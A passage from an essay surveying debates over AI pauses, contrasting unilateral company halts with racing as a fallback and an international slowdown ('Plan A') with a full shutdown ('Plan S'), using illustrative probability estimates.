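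He objects to the harm term in the worked example. If the fallback can succeed only where technical work suffices, campaigning must raise the chance of a halt by at least 1.25 points for each point it takes off the fallback's chance of survival in those cases. Suppose one company's closure took 2 points off that chance and added half a point to the chance of a halt. The overall chance of survival would fall by 0.8 points. But this conclusion depends on whether campaigning damages the fallback.

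Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that much of humanity's hope lies in preparing for that case. He still expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help both the pursuit of a pause and those preparations. Public alarm, for example, could make a company take alignment more seriously even if it kept working. He also thinks the world as a whole should pursue a pause while preparing for failure, but that it's not obvious each person or group should do both. A campaign that only demanded a halt could therefore be sensible as long as other people were working on the preparations.

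A company could also pause without giving up its competitive position. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a developer that halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Such a pause would do little harm to the fallback and would show whether rivals would reciprocate, which nobody knows yet. Irving warns that companies may find a conditional pause no easier to agree to than a simple one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, which companies seldom do. Setting the decision date in advance would help, because management would then only need to check what rivals had done by that date.

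Vitalik objects to the fallback itself, which he thinks amounts to the same thing as a crude nationalist plan to win the race. Both rest on the reasoning that AI is dangerous, that we are the good people and that we should therefore build it first. He cites an older essay in which Alexander himself preferred reasoned argument to force because argument works better for whoever is right, while force works equally well for anyone. Racing for a lead is like force in this respect, since every company can believe that it is the responsible one.

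*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, though he accepts that they may fail to agree on one. A company would still have to race to gain the lead it later plans to use up. Racing shortens the time left for a treaty, which does harm in scenarios that depend on a halt. However, Vitalik's objection hardly applies to alignment research that a company shares with everyone, and much of the fallback's value could come from that research.

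### Asking for Plan A or Plan S

Supporters of international restrictions also disagree about whether to ask for Plan A's slowdown or Plan S's shutdown. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues think their shutdown agreement is worth its costs to industry and financial markets because racing is riskier.

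The choice depends on how long a shutdown would last and how dangerous Plan A would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if a shutdown lasts until superintelligence is safe to build, and a 30 percent chance if it collapses into a race. On Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, a shutdown is better only if it has at least an 85 percent chance of lasting. For someone who thinks Plan A is 50 percent likely to end in catastrophe, a 31 percent chance is enough. Soares's pessimism about doing alignment research with AI's help therefore explains most of his preference for Plan S, even if he and Kokotajlo agree about diplomacy.

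In a discussion of the scenario, Kokotajlo argued that 100,000 secret chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, because legal AI projects would be far ahead, but might give it a large one if everyone else had stopped. However, Forethought points out that Plan A's threat of mutual destruction works only while both governments remain convinced that a fast race is unacceptably dangerous, which could change with a new president or a shift in public opinion.

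People also disagree about which plan is more likely. In an exchange under *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant says that political momentum favors Plan S much more, and calls handing control to AI in little more than a decade abhorrent. Another replies that no deal can last for millennia, and that once it ended the world would have to choose again, possibly in a harder race against a stronger China. There is some momentum for Plan S, since the best-known statement and the Sanders bill both ask for bans, but Plan A offers governments and voters growing wealth in return for restraint.

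Campaigners may not have to choose between the two plans yet. Plan A also begins with a temporary worldwide stop to training, and Lifland would pause first and then negotiate towards either plan. Both need much the same inspectors and list of chips. However, leaving the choice open could reduce support. A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* fears that opponents of technology would make a temporary pause permanent, because companies would have to prove their systems safe to people who would never be satisfied. This fear has some basis, since Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

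Chips are the only issue where waiting is difficult, because Plan A would build many more of them, while some supporters of Plan S would dismantle the factories that make them. Freezing production during the negotiations, much as Davidson suggests, would leave both options open.
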